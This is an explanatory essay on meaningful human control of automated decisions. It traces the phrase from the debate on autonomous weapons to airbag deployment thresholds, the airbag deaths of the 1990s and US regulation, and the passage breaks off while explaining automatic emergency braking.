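# Meaningful human control of automated decisions, from airbags to lending

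## What meaningful human control means and where the phrase comes from

Meaningful human control of an automated system means that people can change what the system does, and that their control provides a basis for holding someone responsible for it. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, or a clerk who signs whatever the computer puts on the screen, has control in name only. Campaigners and diplomats began to use the phrase about weapons in the early 2010s. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to cars, medicine and decision software.

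Airbags and bank loans show why "meaningful human control" is hard to define. An airbag has to fire a fraction of a second after a crash begins, before any person could approve it, whereas a bank can have someone read a loan application before refusing it. If control means that a person approves each decision, nobody controls an airbag, yet few people would say that airbags are out of control. But if it is enough that someone once wrote the rules, a bank whose software rejects applications unread has as much control as a bank whose staff look at every case, which also seems wrong.

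### Decisions, windows and loops

An automated decision is an outcome that a system produces by applying a rule or a trained model to data, such as whether to fire an airbag or approve a loan. A person may or may not confirm it before it takes effect. Each decision has a decision window, the time between when the relevant information exists and the last moment when acting still helps. An airbag's window opens when the sensors register the crash and closes when the occupant has moved too far forward for the bag to cushion the blow. A home loan's window opens when the bank has the applicant's papers and may stay open for days, until the house goes to another buyer.

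The time a person has to intervene is not the same as the time the machine takes to run. A credit model may return a score in milliseconds, but the bank doesn't have to act on it that quickly. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) list the mismatch in speed first among the ways artificial intelligence challenges human control. They describe a driver who has no time to react when a car's automation reaches its limits, and also mention automated decision-making that handles too much data too quickly for anyone to monitor. These seem to be different problems. Physics sets the driver's limit, while in an office with thousands of files the limit comes from staffing. Each applicant could wait, but the employer has not hired enough people to read the files, and it could hire more.

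People can control an automated decision in advance, in the moment or afterwards. Control in advance includes designing and testing the system, setting thresholds, approving it and limiting its use. Control in the moment means approving, vetoing, overriding or stopping a decision before it takes effect. Control afterwards includes review, appeal, correction, compensation, investigation and recall. Nobody can control an airbag in the moment, so control depends on the engineers who set the firing threshold beforehand and on the investigators and recall campaigns that follow a failure. A bank can use all of these methods on a loan, and the question is which of them it owes the applicant.

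Military writers describe the same choices in terms of a loop. Wood (2026) gives the usual definitions. With a human *in* the loop, a person takes a direct part in the system's decision. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts without needing human input, but a person can override it throughout. With the human *out* of the loop (Wood writes "off the loop"), nobody can guide or override the system once it is running. An airbag in a moving car works this way.

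Oversight, involvement, intervention and control are often used interchangeably in this subject, but they differ in meaning. *Oversight*, the term used in the European Union's AI Act, means monitoring a system in use, with the ability to step in. *Involvement* means that a person takes a real part in a particular decision. Data protection law treats a decision without it as "solely automated". An *intervention* is a single act of stepping in, such as halting a machine or sending a file back, and an override is an intervention that replaces or cancels the system's output. *Control* is wider, since it also includes design and testing beforehand and recall afterwards. The engineer who set an airbag's threshold therefore has a good deal of control, despite overseeing nothing at the moment of the crash. A guard who watches a screen formally has oversight, but has no control if the stop button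 always works too late.

### A phrase from the debate on weapons

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British not-for-profit that works on the control of weapons, thought the pledge settled little. A month later its *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the pledge with a 2011 doctrine note from the minister's department. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step, and would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

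Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so every weapon is already under human control if the term is defined loosely enough. Article 36 called that amount of control clearly insufficient and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The people planning and launching an attack would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

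Later that year the group turned to token operators. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for the United Nations talks in Geneva, pointed out that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop guarantees nothing if that person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. By the time of Article 36 (2016), a background paper by the group's managing partner Richard Moyes, the thought had settled into two premises:

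- A machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever is broadly unacceptable.
- A person who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

So humans must have some control, and it must involve more than pressing a button. Moyes deliberately left open how much more. He wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the form of control needs further definition, and that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question unanswered. He preferred "meaningful" in part because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

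The premise about button-pressing applies easily to civilian life. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal is in the same position as the operator with the light. The premise about force is harder to apply. An airbag exerts considerable force on a human body with no person taking part at the time, and almost nobody finds this unacceptable. Either the premise covers only force intended to harm, or the engineers' earlier work counts as human control. Much of the later argument depends on whether that work counts.

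Vagueness helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute its success with states partly to "constructive ambiguity" and partly to no longer having to define autonomy. Delegates could discuss how much control people should keep without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. Abbink and colleagues add that the phrase, unlike a ban, left room for some autonomous functions in weapons.

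The vagueness also caused problems. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, which are different demands. Some campaigners built the phrase into their definition of what they opposed. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

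Wood reports that the group of government experts in Geneva now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control", probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) proposes "mindful human control", which emphasizes users' awareness of their own biases, and cites Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who would prefer "meaningful human deliberation". Both proposals concern the state of mind of a person at the controls, so neither helps much when a decision must be made too quickly for a person to be there.

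### What control is for

One way to make the phrase more specific is to ask what would go wrong without such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, reviewed the ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons and derived three jobs for the human controller from them.

The person is there to catch errors, as a "fail-safe actor". This can add safety even when the machine performs better overall, because people and machines make different mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might come to outperform soldiers on average. But in adversarial tests, where researchers look for inputs that fool a system, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human operator would easily notice.

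Control also makes somebody responsible, and the authors' term for this is "accountability attractor". Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. The commander can say the error was unforeseeable, the programmer can say she wrote one part of a complex system, and the manufacturer can say nobody could have tested the weapon on every battlefield. All three may be honest. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and nobody may have had either. The authors think that making the state pay for all damage would not close this gap in responsibility, because compensation and punishment serve different purposes.

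The remaining job is to act as "moral agency enactor": a person, not an artefact, should take decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property. This reason would hold even if the machine never erred and the chain of responsibility were perfectly clear. It rests on an idea they develop from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that killing someone without any person having decided to do so is a form of disrespect.

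For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini want all three jobs done in every case. Other automated decisions probably don't all need the same. An airbag's errors need to be caught, though only in advance and afterwards, and its manufacturer needs to answer for it. There is little reason to demand that a person decide about each occupant, since the airbag passes no judgement on anyone and the occupant would rather have it inflate than wait for someone to deliberate. The demand is stronger for a loan, because a refusal is a judgement about a named person and can decide whether a family buys a house. An applicant might reasonably object to having no human being behind the refusal, even if the model's figures were right, though how much weight that objection deserves is open to argument. A reviewer who catches errors needs different tools from one who gives the applicant a hearing, and a rule that requires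 only "human control" doesn't specify which kind of reviewer the bank should hire.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical account in 2018. It sets two conditions, which Wood quotes before attacking one of them. *Tracking* requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include plain facts that bear on what one should do, such as that an object is a tank. *Tracing* requires that what the system does lead back to at least one person who properly understands how it behaves and their own moral responsibility for it. Both conditions draw on an older theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

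The sensor in a lift door is a simple case. Infrared beams cross the doorway, and the closing door reopens when something breaks one. The relevant reasons are to avoid trapping anyone and to let the lift leave once the doorway is clear. The door tracks these reasons when it reopens for an arm or a pushchair and closes when nothing is in the way. It fails to track them if a dog's lead is too thin to break a beam, or if the lowest beam passes above a toddler's hand. Tracing concerns the person who chose the beam spacing and closing force, and the other person who signed the maintenance contract. The door meets the tracing condition if at least one of them understands what the sensor cannot detect and accepts responsibility for any injury that results.

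A door can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the manufacturer has gone out of business and the building manager wrongly believes that the beams reach the floor. The door may go years without hurting anyone, but nobody who understands it is responsible for it. If instead an engineer knows about the gap she has left and approves the door to save money, it is clear who is responsible, but the door still closes on the child's hand.

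Neither condition requires a person to be present when the lift door closes, so a door with good sensors passes with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail, but the failure they describe is in the weapon's responsiveness. Such weapons cannot track the reasoning that the laws of war require and are too inflexible to adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

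Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. In his example, he sets an office thermostat to a temperature he likes, and a colleague with a medical condition, who may fall ill if the room is too cold, comes for a meeting. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason to keep the room warmer. Wood says that he still controls the thermostat and has only forgotten about his colleague. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence. If every unforeseen circumstance removed control, a rifleman would lose control whenever there was an unexpected gust of wind.

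This seems right about thermostats and rifles, whose owners can act on a reason once they think of it. It is less convincing about systems that people install so that they don't have to think about each case. A defender of tracking could reply that we should judge the thermostat, its owner and the office routines together, and that this whole arrangement did fail to respond to a sick colleague. Calling the failure negligence identifies who is to blame, but tracking is more useful to someone who is still designing the arrangement and wants to prevent illness.

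### Which person, and control of what

The tracing condition requires understanding from one or more "relevant" people but does not specify who counts as relevant. In lending, many people could. The designers of a credit model choose the records that train it. The bank decides which facts about an applicant to include, such as income, past debts, or even shopping habits. A loan officer sees the output and may be able to change it. The applicant can correct a wrong entry if someone tells her which entries counted. Legislators and regulators decide where anyone may use such a model.

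These people control different things, and one kind of control does not make up for the lack of another. If a bank seldom lent in certain districts and trained its model on its own lending history, an officer who overturns one bad refusal does not change the model, which can still refuse the next applicant from the same street. A designer who fully controls the training data may have no say in whether the bank uses a credit card model for mortgages. The person must also be suited to the role. An override button gives little control to an employee who has no training in credit and cannot find out what the score is based on.

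When a company says its system is under human control, it helps to ask which human it means and which part of the system that person can change. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes control as emerging from many people and machines interacting over a long period, with some moral decisions made well before a problem occurs and others made just before or during it. This is probably how most large systems work, and it makes tracing harder because each person can blame the others.

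### Must control happen at the time of the decision?

The main dispute is whether control in advance can ever be enough by itself. Article 36 said in 2013 that setting a weapon's parameters is not enough. Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, wanted people to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise. He argues that a system can still be under meaningful human control even if nobody can stop or steer it after launch.

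Wood begins with weapons that hardly anyone objects to for lack of human control. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery and launch self-guiding missiles. Missile defences on ships and vehicles often work with no person in or on the loop. If control must be simultaneous with the decision, people control none of these weapons. Wood takes this as a reason to reject the requirement.

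Wood then describes control in advance as setting limits on a weapon and its use. Some limits are physical, such as a five-mile range that prevents a weapon from attacking a city fifty miles away. Others restrict where and when the weapon is used, or the criteria by which it picks out a target. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that works by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the field. Each limit rules out some possible outcomes. Wood borrows from Sean Welsh a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He holds that only the policy loop matters for control.

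The argument holds only if the user knows the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and acts in good faith, and Wood excludes systems that go on learning after release. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, discusses a related idea, the "advance control directive", a contract in which people would authorise beforehand what a system does in operations that run faster than real time or very slowly.

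Amoroso and Tamburrini made the strongest case against Wood's position before he wrote. They rank five arrangements from the most human control to the least. In the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. In the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. In the third, a program selects the target and a person must approve it. In the fourth, a program attacks while a person watches and can abort. In the fifth, a program selects and attacks targets based on goals set at the planning stage. They call this last arrangement "boxed autonomy" when it has operational limits, and they hold that those limits alone are not enough unless they are so narrow in space and time that each targeting decision can still be reliably traced to a person.

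Their reason is that conditions change after a person launches a weapon. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. The commander's control depends on the area continuing to match what he or she understood of it at launch. In those nine hours the enemy may move a radar next to a school or a hospital. Article 36 argued more generally in 2016 that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer time of operation mean less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's own intentions may change.

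Amoroso and Tamburrini also test the limits of their rule. They consider targeting fully human when a salvo of missiles is sent to destroy one specific line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do not consider it fully human when a Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" for anything matching its criteria, though they admit the case is borderline. They add that the Brimstone's original, purely autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

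The two sides disagree less than the phrase "ban in disguise" suggests. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, and in 2016 it said only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for systems that run for longer. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow missile defences under human supervision. Wood agrees that precautions have to increase as the distance between release and impact grows. The two sides disagree about whether enough precaution can always make up for that distance. Wood thinks that distance in itself never removes control. He seems too confident given the example of the Harpy, because however careful the commander is at launch, he can't know where the radar will be eight hours later. Wood's argument is much stronger for short and repetitive events, where the people who set the limits can know nearly everything that will matter.

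An airbag operates within very narrow limits. It acts once, on one kind of event, over a very short time. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes allow that "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that it may come from another system or process where people are too slow. On that view, an automatic safeguard can intervene, so long as identifiable people remain accountable for it.

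None of this excuses the bank. Wood's argument gets much of its force from cases in which nobody could act in time, and the loan officer can. Applicants also differ in ways that whoever set the threshold did not foresee, which is a milder form of the Harpy's problem. Still, having a person make the decision may achieve less than it seems to. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervising a machine much faster than its supervisor gives only an illusion of control. Wood makes a similar complaint about software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a soldier. The soldier sees the recommendation first, and it influences all their later thinking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, then leads the soldier to defer to it. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading" and says that people who merely defer to them control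 nothing, even though they take every final decision. A loan officer who sees the score before she opens the file runs the same risk, however many days she has. Wood does not think all decision support has this effect, and he expects design and training to make a large difference.

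## Airbags: decisions fixed before the crash

In a serious frontal crash, an airbag's electronics have roughly a hundredth of a second to fire the bag, so people can control it only before or after the crash. The driver cannot override it, although drivers can often override automatic braking. In the 1990s, airbags that worked as designed killed children in minor collisions. The response of engineers and regulators is a good test of whether control in advance is enough.

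### How an airbag fires

The control unit is a small computer, usually near the middle of the car. It contains accelerometers, which measure how sharply the car is slowing. Many cars have additional sensors at the front, where the impact arrives sooner. Engineers call the pattern of readings from a crash the crash pulse. The simplest method adds up the deceleration over time to get the speed lost so far, and fires the airbag when that figure passes a threshold.

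Lost speed is a crude guide to whether an airbag should fire. A car that hits a pole between its main structural beams slows gently at first, so its early readings can resemble those from a harmless bump. The software therefore also uses other features of the pulse, such as how abruptly the deceleration changes.

Engineers tune the software against "no fire" events, such as a knock against a kerb, where the bag would do no good, and "must fire" events, where the occupant needs it. They accept either outcome in the transition zone between the two. The paper *Threshold Time-to-fire Determination for SRS to Control Occupant Injuries* draws these boundaries using computer models and physical tests, based mainly on injury values, how far the occupants moved and how close they came to the bag. The result is a matrix of crash types, vehicle speeds and firing times.

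A single faulty sensor could set off an airbag when there is no crash, so control units generally deploy the bag only when two independent sensors register a crash. An electric current then ignites a propellant or releases stored gas, and the bag fills in about 30 milliseconds.

Under an old rule of thumb, "5 inches, 30 milliseconds", the airbag should be full before the occupant has moved 5 inches (about 125 mm). Inflation takes 30 ms, so the control unit has to fire the airbag 30 ms before that point. An unbelted occupant keeps moving at the car's original speed while the car slows down around him. If the car's deceleration *a* is constant, he moves *d* = ½*at*² relative to the car in time *t*. At 15 g (147 m/s²), he covers 125 mm in √(2 × 0.125 ÷ 147) seconds, or 41 ms. Subtracting the 30 ms for inflation leaves the control unit 11 ms to decide whether to fire.

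| Constant deceleration | Time to move 125 mm | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 71 ms | 41 ms |
| 10 g | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| 15 g | 41 ms | 11 ms |
| 20 g | 36 ms | 6 ms |

These figures are only illustrations, because real deceleration builds up and varies during a crash. The permitted distance also depends on the car. *Crash Sensing and Algorithm Development for Frontal Airbag Systems Using CAE Methods* (2004) gives 94 mm for the driver's bag in the vehicle studied, which at 15 g would leave less than 6 ms. *Airbag Sensor Fire Time* (Shokoohi, 1995) describes a method that uses the whole crash pulse and the space available in the vehicle, and relates the firing time to the occupant's likely injuries.

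The control unit also has to predict how bad the crash will be from very little data, collected in its opening moments. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) and slowing at 15 g takes 91 ms to stop. After 11 ms it has lost only about an eighth of its speed, and the occupant has moved less than a centimetre relative to the car. A person needs about 200 ms just to press a button when a light comes on, and by then the car would have been at rest for a tenth of a second.

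Firing an airbag late can be worse than not firing it. An unbelted person may already have reached the steering wheel or dashboard, so the bag inflates against them. The decision window therefore ends when firing the airbag could kill the person.

### Who chose the thresholds

Carmakers set the thresholds, and outsiders have trouble finding out what they are. In *Air Bag Deployment Criteria*, forensic scientists Kendall and Solomon (2014) explain that the algorithms are proprietary, so they propose estimating a car's thresholds from its stiffness and weight.

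The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, influences thresholds indirectly. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 specifies crash tests and the highest injury readings a test dummy may show. The regulator chooses the speed, the barrier, the size of the dummy and whether it wears a belt, and the maker decides how to pass the tests.

Those choices reflected how few Americans wore seat belts at the time. Only 14 percent of drivers did in 1983, according to NHTSA's 2010 review *Special Crash Investigations*. The following year the agency amended the standard to phase in protection that needed no action from the occupant, either airbags or automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. In the main test, a car carrying an unbelted dummy the size of an average man crashed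 into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph. To stop an unbelted man in such a crash, an airbag has to inflate fast and hard. Until 2000 the standard did not require carmakers to show what the same airbag would do to a child.

A test can also change the threshold for deploying an airbag unintentionally. If makers had to protect an unbelted dummy at very low speeds, they might set airbags to deploy in crashes where most people would be better off without them. NHTSA saw this risk in 1999 and proposed not to run the unbelted barrier test below 18 mph.

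### The deaths of the 1990s

An airbag pushes hardest as it begins to inflate. The cover breaking open or the bag unfolding can strike the head or neck of anyone very close to it. NHTSA concluded in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) that being close to the airbag was the one thing common to everyone who had died this way. A rear-facing seat on the front passenger side puts a baby's head next to the dashboard. Older children without belts slid forward when the driver braked just before the crash, and some short drivers sat close to the wheel.

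NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths up to 1 January 2009, of whom 191 were children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of these deaths, 198 occurred from 1990 to 1999, with a peak of 52 in 1997. Many of the victims, including 58 of the drivers, were not wearing seat belts, but others had taken the normal precautions. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California died in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph, although she and her rear-facing seat were properly secured.

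NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the same date, about 95 for each death they caused. They were a success overall, but the benefits and harms fell on different groups. In November 1996, NHTSA said it faced "a serious dilemma". It put the number of drivers saved at 1,500 and the number killed at 19. Among passengers, airbags had saved 164 and killed 32, and 31 of the dead were children. Passenger airbags were saving about five people for every one they killed, far below the overall ratio.

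The airbags worked as designed. They fired because the crash had crossed a threshold, and the engineers had not made that threshold depend on who was in the seat. In terms of the tracking condition, the system responded to the severity of the crash but not to the presence of a baby. A supervisor with a stop button could not have helped, because the mistake was in the rule and the bags deployed too fast for anyone to intervene.

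People could still correct the rule, but first they had to notice the deaths. NHTSA's investigators confirmed the first airbag death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Kindelberger reports that the agency's routine national sample of crashes did not include an airbag death until 1997. By the end of 1996, airbags had killed 74 people, according to the final count. The agency knew about many of these deaths only because it had set up special investigations of individual crashes.

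Even so, its count of deaths lagged. When it wrote its rule on switches in November 1997, it had identified 87 deaths. The final count through the end of that year is 126. The later cutoff explains part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from cases that investigators found or confirmed later.

### A switch for some owners

US law prohibits dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment that the government requires. In January 1997 NHTSA proposed an exemption that would let any owner have an airbag deactivated after reading a brochure about the consequences. The final version, NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), was much narrower and allowed only a switch, so that the owner could turn the airbag back on for people who needed it. Owners had to declare that they or another user of the car belonged to a risk group, and the agency had to approve each request before a shop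 could fit the switch. A light would show when the airbag was off.

CDC's *Approval of Installation of Air Bag On-Off Switches For Certain Motor-Vehicle Owners* lists four risk groups: babies who must ride in the front seat, children aged 1 to 12 who must ride there, drivers who cannot sit at least 10 inches from the steering wheel's airbag, and people with certain medical conditions.

NHTSA dropped the idea of letting owners freely turn off airbags because it thought most would choose badly. Nearly everyone could avoid the danger by wearing a belt and moving the seat back, and anyone outside the risk groups would be less safe with the bag off. Even if owners judge risk well, giving them more freedom can put someone else at more risk, because the person who turns off a passenger airbag is often not the passenger.

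The switch is the closest the airbag has come to control in the moment. A parent setting off knows there is a baby in the front seat, which a 1997 control unit generally did not detect. But the parent has to remember to turn the airbag back on when an adult gets in. NHTSA raised this problem in the Federal Register (2024) as a reason to fit fewer switches.

Carmakers were also making the bags gentler. In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let them certify cars with a sled test instead of the unbelted barrier crash, which made it easier to reduce the bags' power quickly. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 model-year cars had an airbag death rate 66 percent lower than cars from the two previous model years. The agency attributed part of this drop to changes in behaviour. Among young children in cars with passenger airbags, the share riding in the back seat rose from about 70 percent in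 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999.

### Airbags that sense the occupant

The longer-term answer was to use information about the occupant in the decision. NHTSA's rule of May 2000 added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old to tests that had used a dummy of an average man. To protect children on the passenger side, makers could fit a weight sensor or similar device that suppresses the bag when a child is in the seat, design a bag that inflates gently enough not to injure a child dummy placed against the dashboard, or combine the two methods. The driver's-side test for gentle inflation placed the small female dummy against the steering wheel.

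The rule was also meant to prevent airbags from firing late. It added a crash test, with a belted small female dummy, in which only part of the car's front hits a deformable barrier. The car slows more gradually than it would against a rigid wall, so it is harder for the sensors to recognise the crash in time. A maker whose software worked well only in the wall test would have to improve it.

The main dispute was over the maximum speed for crash tests with unbelted dummies. Several consumer and safety groups wanted to keep it at 30 mph. Carmakers, airbag suppliers and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted 25 mph because they feared that the higher speed would lead manufacturers to make airbags more powerful again. A more powerful airbag could help an unbelted adult in a fast crash but harm a child in a slow one. The test speed mattered a great deal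 because 72 percent of the people airbags had saved by March 2000 had not been wearing a belt.

NHTSA chose 25 mph. It thought this was unlikely to reduce protection in high-speed crashes but could not rule that out, and given the uncertainty, it favoured the people most at risk from the airbags. It issued this part of the rule as an interim measure and planned to collect more data and ask for comments again. The choice was partly technical, but crash tests could not determine how much risk to a child is acceptable for a given benefit to an unbelted adult.

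Airbag deaths have fallen sharply, but the sensors explain only part of the decline. Confirmed deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to 14 in 2002 and to one in 2008. Makers did not have to start phasing in the new airbags until September 2003, so about three-quarters of the decline came before the requirement. Weaker bags and a campaign to move children to the back seat were probably the cause of that earlier decline. In surveys for the campaign, the share of parents who thought children of eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag dropped from 78 percent in 1996 to 18 percent in 2002. Still, in 2024 NHTSA reported no confirmed airbag deaths among children in any car certified to the advanced standard.

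NHTSA had expected advanced airbags to make switches unnecessary, and its exemption covers only vehicles built before September 2015. In 2024 the agency proposed instead to keep switches available indefinitely for a small group of people whose risks the sensors may be unable to detect, and to stop offering them for babies in cars that already suppress the airbag. Public interest seems slight. NHTSA invited comments in July 2025 on the process for requesting a switch and received none.

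### Recorders, defects and recalls

Investigators often begin with the airbag control unit, which in most modern cars also records crash data. It typically stores the car's speed and braking in the last seconds before impact, whether the driver wore a belt, how much speed the car lost and how many milliseconds passed before the bag fired. This record, more exact than most human decisions leave, lets an engineer compare when the bag fired with when it should have.

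A record helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2014 General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine and could stop the airbags from firing, even in a violent crash. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some of its engineers had known about the slipping switch for about a decade, but the company had long treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers. The airbags failed because the system disabled them when the ignition was off, not because the thresholds were wrong. Nobody had properly allowed for a car that was switched off but still moving at speed.

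Software faults can also take years to reach a recall. TFLcar's *Jeep Recalls 419K 2022-2026 Grand Cherokee and Grand Cherokee L SUVs* (2026) describes a defect in the airbag control unit. A temporary fault in a door pressure sensor could stay active for the life of the sensor, which might delay the side airbags in some crashes. The manufacturer learned of the problem from warranty claims in February 2023 and decided on a recall in May 2026. A warning light and chime alert the driver when the fault occurs. Dealers reprogram the unit, so one correction changes the decision in all 419,035 vehicles if their owners bring them in.

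In *Hyundai Recalls 37,901 Kona Electric And Veloster N Vehicles*, Abraham (2026) reports a more complete failure, in which corrupted data in the control unit can switch the airbags off. Hyundai knew of 331 incidents but no crashes or injuries, and its repair is also a software update. The company caught the fault early, but it did not plan to write to owners until January 2027, about two months after its recall report.

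Sensors that protect children from airbags can also fail. Artvoice's *Honda Civic Recall Covers 100,000 Vehicles For An Airbag Sensor* (2026) describes a part in the front passenger seat that can crack in humid conditions and short-circuit. The system may then treat a child as an adult and fire the airbag. Honda had 228 warranty claims and no reported injuries. The fault brings back the danger of the 1990s in a car whose owner has good reason to think engineers have removed it. Even with a working sensor, the back seat is safer for a child.

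Regulators and makers were still dealing with other airbag problems in late 2026. *Over 1.2M Ford Explorers investigated over airbags deploying unexpectedly* (Miller, 2026) reports a federal investigation of cars made from 2021 onwards. *Over 1 million more Honda and Toyota vehicles recalled over risk* (Viviani, 2026) covers recalls at two more makers in the same month. Because every copy of a model follows the same design, a single mistake can affect a large number of vehicles, though people can still find it after the cars are on the road.

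Most recalls are voluntary, which works less well when the responsible company is hard to find. In 2023 NHTSA began to receive reports of replacement inflators that threw metal fragments at drivers in crashes they should have survived. These parts were installed after the cars were sold, so the carmaker had no control over them. The agency opened an engineering analysis in October 2025 and later ordered a recall. *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, by the law firm Sidley, indicates how rare such orders are.

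### Is this meaningful human control?

There is a strong case that airbags are under meaningful human control. Identifiable people set the thresholds and chose the tests. When the results were unacceptable, they weakened the bags, moved children to the back seat, allowed on-off switches and rewrote the standard. Deaths caused by airbags fell from dozens a year to almost none, although nobody approved individual deployments. Wood's argument for control in advance fits airbags well, since engineers can reproduce a crash many times in a laboratory.

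But the 1990s also show that this argument is incomplete. Even in this narrow setting, the people who wrote the rule failed to include something as basic as who was sitting in the seat, though they had some warning. NHTSA had addressed the danger to people close to the bag in research and rulemaking before the 1990s, and in December 1991 it told parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. It did not require tests with child dummies until 2000. So by 1991 some people had at least part of the understanding that tracing calls for, but for much of the decade no test turned it into a requirement. Control in advance was adequate only once someone was counting the failures and had the power to change the design.

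A more serious objection is that occupants had little or no choice about airbags. A buyer in 1998 could not choose a new car without them, and most owners could not get permission to turn them off. A child in the passenger seat had no say. Data protection law, which lets people contest some automated decisions, does not cover airbags. The system's average benefit does not answer the objection, since the girl in California would very probably have lived without an airbag in front of her.

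This objection is about fairness and consent, however, and a system under firm human control can still treat somebody unfairly. Letting owners switch off their airbags would not have solved the problem either, because those who overestimated the danger would have disabled bags that were likely to save them or their passengers. People affected by a threshold can reasonably expect those who set it to consider them, explain the trade-off and change the threshold when the evidence changes. NHTSA did this fairly well in 2000, when it published the argument over 25 and 30 mph, named the groups who might be worse off and admitted that its choice was uncertain.

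This is not true of the thresholds inside each car. A maker that sets the airbag to fire in slightly milder crashes may protect some frail occupants but injure others who would have been fine with a seat belt alone. The maker decides this for every buyer, within the limits the tests set. The regulator can check how the car performs in the tests, and investigators can examine a crash afterwards, but an owner usually cannot find out at what speed her own airbag will fire.

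## Emergency braking and automated driving: decisions within seconds

An alert driver on a clear road may have several seconds to notice a stopped lorry and brake, while a driver who looks up late may have less than one. Designers of automatic brakes and self-driving cars can therefore choose, as airbag engineers never could, whether to rely on the driver or build the car to respond without the driver's help.

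### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to find vehicles and people ahead. Software tracks each object and predicts whether it will be in the car's path. It then calculates the time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. As this time shortens, the system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. Many systems then brake lightly, which slows the car slightly and gets the driver's attention, and brake hard only when a crash is otherwise almost certain. If the driver brakes too weakly, the system can add force.

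eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* starts the US test for approaching a stopped car five seconds before the collision would happen. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the test car is then 5 × 22.2 = 111 m away. Suppose the road is dry and the brakes can slow the car at *a* = 9 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/2*a*, or 27 m, which the car would cover in 1.2 seconds at its original speed, so the brakes must come on at least 1.2 seconds before the collision would happen. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must get the warning at least 2.7 seconds before it.

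| Speed towards a stopped car | Distance 5 seconds before collision | Latest useful warning to the driver | Latest moment to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 69 m | 2.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 111 m | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
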